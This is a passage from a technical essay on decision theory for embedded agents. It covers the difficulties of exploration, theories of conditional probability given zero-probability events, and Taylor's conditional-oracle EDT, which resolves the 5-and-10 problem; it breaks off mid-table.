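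Conditional probabilities are also unreliable when the action is rare. The agent calculates P(X | A) by dividing P(X and A) by P(A), and *Musings on Exploration* points out that when both are small, this magnifies any error in them. If the estimate of P(X and A) is off by 0.001, the conditional probability is off by 0.1 when P(A) is 0.01, and by 1 when P(A) is 0.001, which makes it worthless. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) proposes a partial remedy for an agent that chooses among several models of how its actions affect the world. The agent compares what a model predicts with what it expects given that it uses that model, and multiplies the difference by the probability of using it. For a model the agent almost never uses, the result is close to zero however large the difference, so an unreliable conditional probability cannot disqualify the model. The agent then relies on the model's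 own prediction.

Deliberate randomizing avoids the fault in the robot example, as long as the random choice affects only the action. But the environment may also respond to whether the agent is exploring. *Musings on Exploration* describes the Troll Bridge problem, in which a troll blows up a bridge exactly when an agent crosses it in order to explore. Staying put is worth 0.5, crossing safely is worth 1, and being blown up is worth 0. An agent that starts with a low estimate of the value of crossing will cross only to explore, so it will get 0 each time it crosses, even though it would get 1 if it crossed because it thought crossing was best.

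The essay argues that this test is unfair because a similar trap could be set for almost any method of learning. A troll could respond to a coin toss, which would interfere with randomized trials, one of the best ways to learn about causes. It could also respond to a high estimate of what the agent would learn by crossing. This argument reasonably defends exploration as a way to learn, but it doesn't give the agent a correct expectation for crossing by choice.

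A less contrived difficulty arises when the environment contains a predictor with less computing power than the agent, as in the problem Agent Simulates Predictor. Newcomb's problem can again serve as the example, with 10 or nothing in the large box and 1 in the small one. The predictor can work out what the agent usually does, but cannot tell when it explores. The table compares this predictor with one that can tell when the agent explores.

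| Predictor | Agent's usual choice | edt(large box only) | edt(both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cannot tell when the agent explores | large box only | 10 | 11 |
| cannot tell when the agent explores | both | 0 | 1 |
| can tell when the agent explores | large box only | 10 | 1 |
| can tell when the agent explores | both | 10 | 1 |

If the predictor cannot tell when a habitual one-boxer will make an exception and take both boxes, the agent finds that it gets 11 on those rare occasions. It therefore starts taking both boxes as a rule, the predictor notices, and the agent gets 1 from then on. The conditional expectation of 11 was accurate, but only while the agent rarely took both boxes. If the predictor can tell, the same agent settles on one-boxing and gets 10.

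Early exploration is meant to bring about this better case. An early stage of the logical inductor, which has had little time to calculate, determines whether the agent will explore. A predictor of modest power can repeat that calculation and predict the exploration. By the time the agent chooses, however, the later stages of its own inductor also have the result. When that result is not to explore, as it usually is, they again give the alternatives negligible probability.

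A reader of *Musings on Exploration* suggests that an agent could learn from other agents' exploration. An agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ can simulate an agent with a brain of size 10⁹⁹⁹ facing the same two bills, and see what happens when the simpler agent explores. This would help even if the agent faces the choice only once. The essay's author replies that in the usual formulation the agents still explore forever.

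### Nisan's environment for studying counterfactuals

Nisan designed a test environment around the difficulty with early exploration. The agent reports a probability distribution over outcomes for each action. The environment usually carries out the action with the highest expected utility according to that report, but occasionally carries out an exploratory action instead. Before reporting, the agent receives a prior that correctly describes its own behaviour, and an observation that may reveal whether exploration is about to happen. The prior and the behaviour depend on each other, so they have to form a fixed point. The post defers the proof that one exists.

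An agent does well if it obtains high utility and its forecast for the action that occurs is accurate. Exploration gives every action a positive prior probability, so the agent can do fairly well by ignoring the observation and conditioning its prior on each action. But it then misses whatever else it could learn about the world from the observation. If it updates on the observation first, it may learn that no exploration will occur, and some actions then have probability zero. Nisan leaves open what the agent should report for those actions.

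The two standards show how hard it is to check a belief about an untaken action. Suppose that on ordinary days the agent reports a value of 5 for taking the 5 and 0 for taking the 10. It takes the 5, and its forecast for that action is perfect. If it can tell from its observation when exploration is coming, it can report the true value of the 10 on those days only, and its forecasts for the actions it takes will always be accurate. Only its low utility shows that its estimate for the 10 is wrong on ordinary days.

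### The Scary Door problem

In the Scary Door problem, an agent thinks there is some chance that doors of a certain red colour conceal monsters that will destroy the universe if disturbed. If it knew the doors were safe, it would sometimes have a reason to open one, but it can only find out by opening one.

An agent that opens such a door with probability 0.01 each day will almost certainly do so within 1,000 days. Exploring less and less does not save it. At a rate of 1/n from day 2 onwards, the chance that the agent has still not opened a door by day N is

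1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × (N − 1)/N = 1/N

After a million days, that is one in a million. At a rate of 1/n², the agent has an even chance of never opening a door, but for the same reason it may never learn that the doors are safe. If a schedule guarantees enough trials to correct any wrong belief, the agent is certain to open the door eventually.

*Musings on Exploration* gives more familiar examples of actions that nobody should try at random, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or flying downwards when close to the ground. It recommends exploring only when the information is worth more than what the agent gives up to get it. Suppose a familiar option yields 5 a day, and a new one has a 1 per cent chance of yielding 10 every day and a 99 per cent chance of yielding 3. Trying the new option once yields 3.07 on average, 1.93 less than the familiar one. If it turns out to yield 10, the agent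 gains an extra 5 on each later day, so the information is worth 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 per remaining day. The trial is therefore worthwhile if at least 39 days remain after it. For the red door, suppose the chance of the monsters is one in 1,000 and the agent values the loss of the universe at a billion dollars. The expected loss is then a million dollars, which a gain of 5 dollars a day from safe doors would take about 550 years to offset.

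By this standard, the agent should leave the door closed, even though it may be wrong about what is behind it. Some researchers conjecture that exploring whenever it is worthwhile would also make an agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations converge. But this method cannot supply the missing beliefs, because it depends on them. The agent needed probabilities for what the untried option would yield before it could work out that 39 days were enough.

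AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, starts with probabilities for what would follow any action, including actions it never takes. It plans with a weighted mixture of computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. Each environment is a function that takes the agent's action as an input and returns probabilities for what happens next, so AIXI never has to divide by the probability of its own action. Its expectations about untried actions depend on the initial weights, which may be bad. According to *Musings on Exploration*, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that some initial weights make AIXI follow one fixed sequence of actions forever, to avoid the risk that any departure leads to permanently minimal reward.

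According to the essay, this risk is acceptable because an agent should usually be able to find evidence about a suspected trap by safer means, such as small-scale nuclear tests in uninhabited areas, and early on it can let a human choose when it suspects one. A commenter is less optimistic and describes a trap in which the agent's hypotheses give correct predictions until a critical moment, so no earlier evidence would have helped.

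### Testing promises instead of conditioning

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not assign probabilities to actions. Its agent faces a long series of decisions. In each one, it chooses an option and estimates that option's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. It considers a list of hypotheses, each with a recommended option and a promised reward. The theory defines a reward only for the option the agent takes.

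The agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often predicts a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must justify rejecting it by testing it. In these tests the agent takes the option the hypothesis recommends, and the sum of actual rewards minus predicted rewards must fall without limit.

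Suppose the 5 is worth 0.5 and the 10 is worth 1, and one of the hypotheses is "take the 10 and get 1". The agent gets 1 every time it tests this hypothesis, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate is always 1. Since the agent must not overestimate, it has to receive 1 on average, which means taking the 10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The argument doesn't depend on how probable it was that the agent would take the 10.

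Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among hypotheses in each round. The highest bidder determines the choice, pays what it promised and receives the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, but each also gets an allowance. In their example, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. The total handed out in a round shrinks towards zero, but the total that any one hypothesis receives over time grows without limit, for the same reason that exploration at a rate of 1/n never ends. In Garrabrant's market, the traders who valued the 10 correctly never had enough money to move the price. In the auction, a correct hypothesis eventually saves enough to win, and it then receives the actual reward from the action it chose.

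The tenth hypothesis on the list receives 0.01/n in round n, so if it starts with nothing, it needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to outbid a rival that always bids 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents behave sensibly only in the limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues leave the rewards of untaken options undefined because of cases like the following. Suppose one option always pays 0.5, and another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it does not. An agent that knew both payoffs and took the better option would contradict itself, because whichever option it chose, the other would have paid more. An agent that meets their two conditions learns to take the 0.5. Many learning theories instead use regret to evaluate an agent, meaning how much less it received than another option would have paid. Here, any agent that does not randomize has a regret of 0.5 in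 every round. Randomizing can reduce the regret, but Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible to require this of a rational agent, since minimizing regret can mean minimizing the reward it receives.

Their theory still has the Scary Door problem. If a hypothesis keeps promising a high reward for opening the red door, the agent has to test it, and the theory ignores any later harm from a disaster because it counts only the reward in the current round. It also does not restrict the choice of an agent that faces the two bills only once, because it restricts only what an agent does in the long run.

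## Can probabilities conditional on a zero-probability event be defined directly?

Exploration gives taking the 5 a nonzero probability, so the ratio formula applies, but the agent must sometimes do what it thinks is worse. An agent could instead stay certain that it will take the 10 and hold a separate belief about what it would find if it took the 5. It would then no longer calculate all its conditional probabilities from its unconditional ones. Philosophers and economists have developed several closely related ways of doing this. These let the agent have an expectation for taking the 5, but they put almost no constraint on what that expectation is.

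### Hajek's case against the ratio formula

Hajek argues that the ratio formula cannot simply be the definition of conditional probability, because people had the concept long before anyone wrote the formula down. A mathematician can introduce a symbol for the ratio and read it aloud as "A slash B". But anyone who reads it as "the probability of A given B" claims that the ratio matches an idea we already use when we learn and decide, and that claim can be wrong.

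His simplest counterexample involves a die. Someone learns that the die landed odd, and so gives probability 0 to its having landed even. The probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, is obviously 1, but the formula gives 0/0.

Some philosophers reply that a rational person never gives probability 0 to anything possible. Hajek answers that ordinary learning breaks this rule, since anyone who becomes certain of some evidence gives probability 0 to its being false. The rule would also make an all-knowing being irrational. He also proves that real-valued probabilities cannot always satisfy it. A dart can land on any of uncountably many points on a line, but a real-valued probability function can give positive probability to only countably many of them.

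One could also accept that these conditional probabilities don't exist. Hajek argues against this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Someone picks a point at random on a perfect sphere. The equator has no area, so the probability that the point is on it is 0. Yet given that the point is on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2.

Hajek keeps the ratio formula as a constraint. If the condition has a probability above 0 and both probabilities in the ratio exist, the conditional probability must equal the ratio. Otherwise, the conditional probability may exist even when the ratio is undefined. This would also help EDT if Spohn and Levi are right that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for its own acts, because the agent could still have probabilities conditional on those acts.

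However, the values in Hajek's clearest examples come from logic (an even result is even) or from symmetry (the two halves of the equator are alike). Neither determines the probability of getting 5 given that the agent takes the 5. The examples make it plausible that an agent can have such a belief, but they don't show how the agent should arrive at one.

### Popper's axioms

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed axioms for conditional probability that do not start from unconditional probability. Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, give a version with four axioms. Writing C(X, A) for the probability of X given A, they amount to this:

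1. Everything is certain given itself: C(A, A) = 1.
2. Given any A that is not contradictory, probabilities obey the usual rules, so the probabilities of two exclusive events add up. (A counts as contradictory if C(not A, A) = 1.)
3. C(X and Y, A) = C(X, A) × C(Y, X and A).
4. If A and B are each certain given the other, they are interchangeable as conditions.

A function that satisfies these axioms is a Popper function. The unconditional probability of X is its probability given something trivially true. If A is trivially true and X has a positive probability, dividing both sides of the third axiom by C(X, A) gives the ratio formula. If X has probability 0, the axiom does not determine C(Y, X), as Myrvold's argument showed.

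The third axiom still connects beliefs about zero-probability events with one another. Suppose an agent is certain that it will take the 10. Given that it takes the 5, it assigns probability 0.5 to the lights being out. Given that it takes the 5 and the lights are out, it assigns probability 0.4 to dropping the bill. The axiom then requires it to assign probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the lights being out and its dropping the bill, given that it takes the 5.

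Beliefs about different actions have no such connection. Easwaran notes that the conditions that matter in decision theory form a partition, meaning exactly one of the possible acts will occur. The third axiom relates a condition to a narrower version of itself, and taking the 5 is not a narrower version of taking the 10. So the axioms let the agent believe anything about the results of taking one bill, whatever it believes about the results of taking the other.

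### Reserve hypotheses and infinitesimal probabilities

In 1991 the economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel described lexicographic probability systems, which are lists of ordinary probability distributions in order of importance. Halpern, in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, explains that the list can be understood as an agent's main hypothesis about how the world works, followed by others in reserve. If the agent observes something that has probability 0 under its main hypothesis, it discards that hypothesis and turns to the next.

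For the two bills, the main hypothesis can be that the agent takes the 10 and gets 10, and the reserve hypothesis that it takes the 5 and gets 5. To find edt(5), the agent uses the first hypothesis on its list that gives taking the 5 a positive probability. This is the reserve hypothesis, so edt(5) = 5. The agent compares two bets using the main hypothesis and turns to the reserve only to break a tie, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

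Another method uses a single distribution in which some probabilities are infinitesimal instead of 0. The logician Abraham Robinson showed in the middle of the last century that infinitesimal numbers are mathematically coherent. The agent can give its main hypothesis the weight 1 − ε and its reserve hypothesis the weight ε, where ε is infinitesimal. The ratio formula then works for the 5:

P(gets 5 | takes the 5) = ε / ε = 1

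If a ratio is not an ordinary real number, the agent can round it to the nearest one. The choice of infinitesimal for ε doesn't matter, because ε cancels out.

### How far do these methods agree?

In 1994 Vann McGee proved that Popper functions and infinitesimal probabilities correspond, and concluded that the two approaches "amount to the same thing". Halpern proves a more general version of the theorem but disagrees with the conclusion. The correspondence leaves out infinitesimal differences between conditional probabilities, and such a difference can determine which option an agent chooses.

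Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε, where ε is infinitesimal. An agent would then rather win a dollar on heads than a dollar on tails, but any ordinary increase in the prize for tails, even to 1.01 dollars, would reverse that preference. Rounded to the nearest real number, both sides have probability 1/2, so no Popper function can represent these preferences. A lexicographic list can represent them by using a fair coin as the main hypothesis and a coin that always lands heads as the tie-breaker.

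Popper functions match only the lists that Halpern calls structured. In a structured list, each hypothesis after the first puts all its probability on possibilities that every earlier hypothesis gives probability 0. The list for the two bills is structured, but the list for the coin is not, because both its hypotheses allow heads.

| Methods | Finitely many possibilities | Infinitely many possibilities |
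|---|---|---|
| Popper functions and structured lists | match one to one | match one to one with countable additivity; without it, some Popper functions have no list |
| Lexicographic lists and infinitesimal probabilities | match if we treat those that rank all bets alike as the same | every list has an infinitesimal counterpart, but not the other way round |
| Popper functions and infinitesimal probabilities | match if we ignore infinitesimal differences | match if we ignore infinitesimal differences |

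Countable additivity is the rule that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. A lottery over all the natural numbers, with every number equally likely, violates this rule, because each number has probability 0 but some number is certain to win. A Popper function can still assign 7 a probability of 1/2 given that the winner is 7 or 12. A lexicographic list would need a hypothesis that gives every number the same positive probability, and no such hypothesis exists. If each number had a probability above 1/1,000, for example, the probabilities of the first thousand would add up to more than 1. If each number instead has an infinitesimal probability ε, no finite set of these probabilities adds up to more than 1.

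Brickhill and Horsten are more favourable to McGee's view. They show that for every Popper function there is an infinitesimal probability function that differs from it only infinitesimally, and vice versa. They also show that their infinitesimal probabilities have a lexicographic representation, and call the three approaches "in a good sense interchangeable". Their results are compatible with Halpern's counterexamples because there is always a first hypothesis at which two of his lists differ, whereas the degrees of infinitesimality in Brickhill and Horsten's theory need not have a comparable starting point.

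The disagreement is minor for an agent with two bills and a few possible payoffs, because all three methods allow the same conditional expectations.

### Limits of ordinary probabilities

An agent with finitely many possibilities can also do without infinitesimals. It can give its reserve hypothesis a small ordinary weight r, calculate conditional probabilities by the ratio formula, and see what they approach as r shrinks to 0. With several reserve hypotheses, it can use the weights r, r², r³ and so on, so that each becomes negligible compared with the one before it. If the list covers every possibility, each of these distributions is fully mixed, meaning it gives every possibility a positive probability. As r shrinks, the conditional probabilities approach the ones the list gives. By Halpern's correspondence, every Popper function on a finite space that allows conditioning on any possible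 event is therefore a limit of fully mixed distributions.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, expects any reasonable account of conditioning on zero-probability actions to be "limit-like" in this way, even if the resemblance isn't obvious. He gives as his reason that Popper's axioms are in some sense equivalent to infinitesimal probabilities, which can be thought of as sequences of ordinary probabilities. He admits that he had not worked out the equivalence in detail.

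The finite construction supports Demski's claim, but uncountably many possibilities cause a problem. By Hajek's theorem, each ordinary distribution in a sequence gives positive probability to at most countably many of the points where a dart might land. The whole sequence therefore gives positive probability to only countably many points, and the rest have probability 0 at every stage. Brickhill and Horsten avoid this by taking a generalised limit over all finite samples of the possibilities instead of following a single sequence. So Demski's claim may still hold in the infinite case, but only with a broader notion of a limit.

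### Small mistakes in games

Game theorists use limits of this kind because a player's plan includes responses to moves that the other players never make. Suppose a newcomer is considering opening a shop next to an established one. If the newcomer stays out, it gets 0 and the established shop gets 4. If the newcomer enters, the established shop can share the market, which gives each 2, or start a price war, which gives each −1.

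In one Nash equilibrium, the newcomer stays out because the established shop plans to respond to entry with a price war. The plan costs the shop nothing, since the newcomer never enters. But it is a bad plan, because if the newcomer did enter, the shop would do better to share the market.

Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection, from 1975, excludes this equilibrium. Selten supposed that a player's hand may slip, so that every move has a small positive probability. If the newcomer enters by mistake with probability r, the two plans give the established shop:

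- price war: 4(1 − r) − r
- sharing: 4(1 − r) + 2r

Sharing is better by 3r, however small r is. An equilibrium is perfect if, for some sequence of mistakes that shrinks to zero, each player's strategy remains a best response to the other players' error-prone strategies. The price war fails this test for every sequence.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson's sequential equilibrium, from 1982, uses mathematical limits to constrain what players believe. Suppose the newcomer can enter with a large stock or a small one, and the established shop cannot see which. If the newcomer is certain to stay out, calculating the probability of a large stock given entry yields 0/0. Kreps and Wilson require this belief to be a limit of beliefs calculated from fully mixed strategies. Each player must also make the best choice given its beliefs, even at points that play never reaches. Halpern reports that later work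 characterised perfect equilibrium with lexicographic probabilities, and sequential equilibrium with a close relative of Popper functions.

Both definitions require only that some suitable sequence of mistakes exists. If entry with a large stock has probability r and entry with a small one has probability r², the established shop becomes certain, as r approaches zero, that an entrant has a large stock. Swapping the probabilities makes it certain of a small one. Sequential equilibrium allows either belief, as long as the rest of the equilibrium fits it. That suffices for a game theorist who wants to rule out equilibria that no sequence supports, but an agent choosing between two bills needs a particular expectation for each bill.

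### A slip and a fault

Suppose an agent is certain that it will take the 5, and that it could take the 10 in only two ways. Its hand could slip harmlessly, in which case it gets the 10 as usual. Or its machinery could develop a harmful fault, in which case it takes the 10 but ends up with a utility of 0. If the slip has probability e and the fault has probability e², then

edt(10) = (10 × e + 0 × e²) / (e + e²) = 10 / (1 + e)

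As e shrinks to 0, this approaches 10. If the slip has probability e² and the fault has probability e, the expectation is 10e / (1 + e), which approaches 0. If both have probability e, the expectation is 5 for every e.

| Probability of slip, of fault | edt(10) when e = 0.1 | edt(10) when e = 0.01 | edt(10) when e = 0.001 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e, e² | 9.09 | 9.90 | 9.99 | 10 |
| e², e | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
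| e, e | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In all three cases, the probability of taking the 10 goes to 0 and the agent knows exactly what follows from a slip and from a fault. All three limits satisfy Popper's axioms, and a lexicographic list can represent each of them by ranking the slip above the fault, ranking the fault above the slip, or giving them equal shares of one reserve hypothesis. If the slip is always three times as likely as the fault, edt(10) is 7.5, and other shares can make it any number from 0 to 10.

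The choice of limit affects what the agent does. If the slip is much more likely than the fault, the agent expects 10 from taking the 10 and takes it, so it cannot consistently be certain of taking the 5. If the fault is much more likely, the agent expects 0 from taking the 10, so it takes the 5, as it predicted. In Taylor's version of the problem, any positive probability of taking the 10 is enough to rule out the bad fixed point, because taking the 10 can lead to only one payoff. Here, the bad fixed point remains when the fault is much more likely, even though every stage of the sequence gives taking the 10 a positive probability.

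Limits on the globe can go wrong in the same way. Hajek points out that the thinner and thinner strips used to approach the equator could be wider in the west than in the east. If every strip is three times as wide in the west, the limiting probability of being in the western hemisphere is 3/4 instead of 1/2. Symmetry is a reason to prefer even strips on the globe, but there is no symmetry between a slip and a fault. The agent may want to leave faults out because it is asking what it would get by taking the 10 on purpose, but the axioms give it no reason to do so because they don't distinguish deliberate acts from accidents.

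A richer number system doesn't settle the matter either. Demski had in mind the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals. One can construct a hyperreal number from an infinite sequence of ordinary numbers and a free ultrafilter, which is a rule for which sets of places in the sequence count as "almost all". Suppose the slip and the fault exchange probabilities at every step while e shrinks, so that edt(10) takes the values 9.09, 0.10, 9.99, 0.001 and so on. This sequence has no ordinary limit. A free ultrafilter counts either the odd places or the even places as almost all, so the answer is 10 with some ultrafilters and 0 with others. Brickhill and Horsten likewise note that their probabilities depend on the ultrafilter they choose.

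One reader of Demski's argument objected to hyperreals because they are not uniquely defined. Another preferred the surreal numbers, a still larger system that requires no ultrafilter. The first reader replied that surreals are worse for this purpose. In any system with infinitesimals, the sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... never gets within an infinitesimal of 0, so it does not approach 0. Almost no familiar limits work in the surreals, and the reader knew of no successful theory of integration for them, although expected utility generally requires integration. The reader advised starting from what the problem requires, which might be only sequences of ordinary numbers.

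That advice is easy to follow for the two bills, where every expectation is a finite sum. Halpern's results for finite spaces require only a list of ordinary distributions, or the real numbers with a single infinitesimal added, and neither involves an ultrafilter. But someone still has to decide whether the slip or the fault comes first. Demski similarly concedes that, for agents that reason about their own code, infinitesimals alone do not show how to assign probabilities to logical statements so that the resulting counterfactuals are reasonable. He thinks Taylor's conditional oracles mainly contribute a particular way of constructing the limits.

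## How do conditional oracles supply the missing beliefs?

A limit of fully mixed distributions can give an agent an expectation for the 5, but someone generally has to choose the sequence of distributions. In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Jessica Taylor derives the sequences from the decision problem itself. She starts from the instability of the bad fixed point, in which an agent certain of taking the 5 may expect anything from the 10. Her theory, conditional-oracle EDT (COEDT), allows a belief state only if it is a limit of states in which every action has positive probability, and the agent itself never has to explore.

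### An oracle that compares conditional probabilities

COEDT starts with a finite set M of programs. Each may toss coins and consult the oracle, and each must always halt and return 0 or 1. The two bills need only three programs:

- A, the agent, returns 1 if it takes the 10 and 0 if it takes the 5.
- Not-A returns 1 when A returns 0, and 0 when A returns 1.
- U, the world, returns 1 if the agent takes the 10 and 0 if it takes the 5.

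The output of U is the agent's utility. Taylor scores the 10 as 1 and the 5 as 0, so the 10 is still the better bill. A world program can represent any utility between 0 and 1 by returning 1 with that probability, so the probability that U returns 1 is also the agent's expected utility.

A conditional oracle is a complete list of yes-or-no answers, one for every way of picking four programs from M. The query (m₁, n₁, m₂, n₂) asks whether

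P(m₁ = 1 | n₁ = 1) > P(m₂ = 1 | n₂ = 1)

The agent can choose with a single query. A takes the 10 if the oracle answers yes to (U, A, U, not-A), and takes the 5 otherwise. The agent is asking whether a utility of 1 is more likely given that it takes the 10 than given that it takes the 5. The agent's own code appears in the query, but this doesn't cause an infinite regress because the agent never runs that code.

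These probabilities depend on the oracle the programs consult, so Taylor considers a probability distribution Q over oracles. All the programs use the same oracle, drawn at random from Q, and Q and the coin tosses together determine how likely each program is to return 1. With three programs there are 3⁴ = 81 queries and so 2⁸¹ possible oracles. Q is fully mixed if it gives every possible oracle a positive probability. Since there are finitely many oracles, the simplest example is the uniform distribution.

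For the two bills, Q affects what happens only through p, the probability that the oracle answers yes to the agent's query. This is also the probability that the agent takes the 10.

### Accurate answers, and where they run out

An accurate oracle should give true answers about the world in which programs use it. To define this, Taylor first lets the questions be about one distribution, Q, while the answers come from another, Q′. She says that Q weakly leads to Q′ if Q′ answers every query about Q accurately. Written out, with all the probabilities taken from Q, the condition compares

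P(m₁ = 1 and n₁ = 1) × P(n₂ = 1) with P(m₂ = 1 and n₂ = 1) × P(n₁ = 1)

Q′ must answer yes with probability 1 if the left side is larger, and no with probability 1 if the right side is larger. If the two sides are equal, Q′ may answer either way or at random.

This compares the conditional probabilities with the denominators multiplied out, so it never divides by zero. But if either condition, n₁ = 1 or n₂ = 1, has probability zero, both sides are zero and Q′ may give any answer.

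For the two bills, the left side is p × (1 − p), because the agent gets 1 whenever it takes the 10. The right side is 0 × p = 0. For each value of p, the table lists the allowed values of p′, the probability of a yes under Q′. The last column uses Taylor's stricter condition, described next.

| p | Left side | p′ if Q weakly leads to Q′ | p′ if Q leads to Q′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 | 1 |
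| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 | 1 |

An agent's beliefs about itself are consistent when p′ can equal p. Under the weak condition, this happens at p = 1 and at the bad fixed point, p = 0.

### Filling the gaps with limits

The stricter condition allows a pair (Q, Q′) only if Q is fully mixed and weakly leads to Q′, or if the pair is a limit of such pairs. For the two bills, Q is fully mixed when p is strictly between 0 and 1, and p′ is then always 1. The pairs (0.1, 1), (0.01, 1), (0.001, 1) and so on approach (0, 1), so the condition allows (0, 1). It doesn't allow (0, 0), because no sequence of pairs with p′ = 1 approaches it. An agent that starts out certain of taking the 5 must now get the answer that the 10 is better.

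For each Q, Taylor then takes the convex hull of the distributions Q′ allowed so far, which adds all their weighted averages. Q leads to every Q′ in the resulting set. The averages add nothing for the two bills, and they would add nothing if M gave rise to a single query. In that case, if some sequences approaching Q justify a yes and others a no, there are fully mixed distributions between them at which the two sides are equal, and these already allow every mixture of yes and no. Taylor thought that the averages might always be there already with many queries at once, but had not proved it.

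A distribution is reflective if it leads to itself. Taylor proves that if Q leads to Q′, then Q also weakly leads to Q′, and that the two relations coincide when Q is fully mixed. A reflective distribution therefore answers accurately wherever the ratio formula applies, and the limits affect only the queries where it doesn't. A reader of *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* observed that the oracle must be right and must also be a limit of slightly wrong oracles.

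### Why a reflective distribution exists

It is not obvious that any distribution meets this definition. The liar-like program, for example, does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If a rule assigned a single accurate probability of a yes to each starting probability, its output would jump from 1 to 0 at one half and never equal its input. But both answers are again acceptable at exactly one half, so the probability can stay there.

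Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers rules like this, which assign a set of points to each point. It guarantees that some point belongs to the set assigned to it if four conditions hold. Taylor checks these conditions for the rule that assigns to each Q everything Q leads to.

The space of points must be closed, bounded and convex. A distribution over finitely many oracles is a finite list of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, and the set of all such lists meets these conditions.

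The set assigned to each point must be nonempty. Any Q can be mixed with a fully mixed distribution, with weight 1 − 1/n on Q and 1/n on the other distribution. Each mixture is fully mixed and weakly leads to some distribution, because one can settle each query separately, giving the required answer if there is one and any answer otherwise. As n grows, the mixtures approach Q. The distributions they lead to may not converge, but some subsequence does because the space is bounded and finite-dimensional, and Q leads to the limit of that subsequence.

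Each set must also be convex, which is the reason for the convex hull.

Finally, the rule must have a closed graph, meaning that if Q₁, Q₂, ... approach Q, and the distributions they lead to approach Q′, then Q leads to Q′. Adding the limits ensures this before the averaging. Averaging preserves it because, in a space of d dimensions, any average of points is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. We can therefore pick a subsequence in which those points and their weights all converge, and the limit is also an average of allowed points.

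### Why COEDT takes the 10

Let Q be any reflective distribution for the two bills. Q leads to itself, so it is an average of distributions that each come from a limit. Each of these distributions has a sequence of fully mixed distributions approaching Q, and a matching sequence of answers.

In a fully mixed distribution, some oracles make the agent take the 10 and others make it take the 5, so both conditional probabilities exist. The agent's utility is 1 given that it takes the 10 and 0 given that it takes the 5, so the accurate answer to its query is yes at every step of every sequence. The answer is therefore also yes with probability 1 in the limit of each sequence and in any average of those limits. Q is such an average, so the agent takes the 10 with probability 1.

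The agent can now be certain of taking the 10 and still have a belief about the 5. The ratio formula gives 0/0 at Q itself, but it gives the same value for the 5 at every fully mixed distribution near Q, and therefore also in the limit. The oracle's answer shows only that the 5 is worth less than the 10. A designer could let the agent estimate how much the 5 is worth by adding coins of known bias to M and having the agent ask whether the 5 is worth more than each coin.

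In the previous section, edt(10) could be anything from 0 to 10, depending on the relative probabilities of the slip and the fault. That problem doesn't arise here, because the fully mixed distributions differ from Q only in the oracle's answers. Every program still runs as written, so if the agent takes the 10, it does so only because the oracle answered yes.

COEDT also supplies the missing belief in Newcomb's problem, at least when the predictor runs the agent's own program with the same oracle and reports the result correctly 95 per cent of the time. In every fully mixed distribution, the agent expects a payoff of 9.5 from taking only the large box and 1.5 from taking both. It therefore takes only the large box, and cannot consistently be certain that it will take both.

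Taylor lists three earlier ways of solving the 5-and-10 problem, each with a drawback. Physical CDT supposes that something forces the agent to take the action being evaluated. If the agent always takes the 10, taking the 5 would break a law of physics, which might have other consequences. Some proof-based agents evaluate an action in a mathematical model where false statements hold, such as one in which arithmetic is inconsistent. Exploring agents sometimes take the worse action. COEDT keeps physics and arithmetic as they are and does not explore, but it evaluates taking the 5 by considering cases in which the oracle is mistaken. In those cases the agent takes the 5, although an accurate answer to its query would have made it take the 10. Taylor acknowledges that this creates other problems.

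A reader suggested a simpler remedy, similar to the chicken rule, in which the agent takes the 10 whenever its model assigns that action probability zero. Taylor replied that asking whether a probability is exactly 0 invites liar paradoxes. Suppose the agent asks an ordinary reflective oracle, "Do I take the 10 with probability above 0?", and takes the 10 if the answer is no. The oracle can always answer yes. The agent then follows its usual procedure and may take the 5 every time, so the true probability of taking the 10 is exactly 0. An ordinary oracle may give either answer when the probability is exactly 0, so answering yes is allowed and the rule never applies.

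### Three actions and an empty threat

COEDT as described chooses between two actions. To handle three, Taylor splits the agent into a chain of two-way choosers. The first either takes one action or passes control to the second, which chooses between the other two. In ordinary game theory, the first chooser may never pass control because it expects the second to choose badly. Taylor at first thought that fully mixed oracles prevent this, illustrating the claim with bills of 5, 10 and 15 dollars, but later found a counterexample.

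In the counterexample, the first chooser either takes 0 or passes, and the second picks 1/2 or 1. Both want to maximize the same utility, so the first should pass and the second should pick 1. In the fully mixed case, all four combinations can occur because the second chooser's program returns a choice even when it doesn't get control.

| First chooser | Second chooser | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
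| passes | picks 1/2 | 0.9899 | 1/2 |
| passes | picks 1 | 0.0010 | 1 |
| takes 0 | picks 1/2 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| takes 0 | picks 1 | 0.0090 | 0 |

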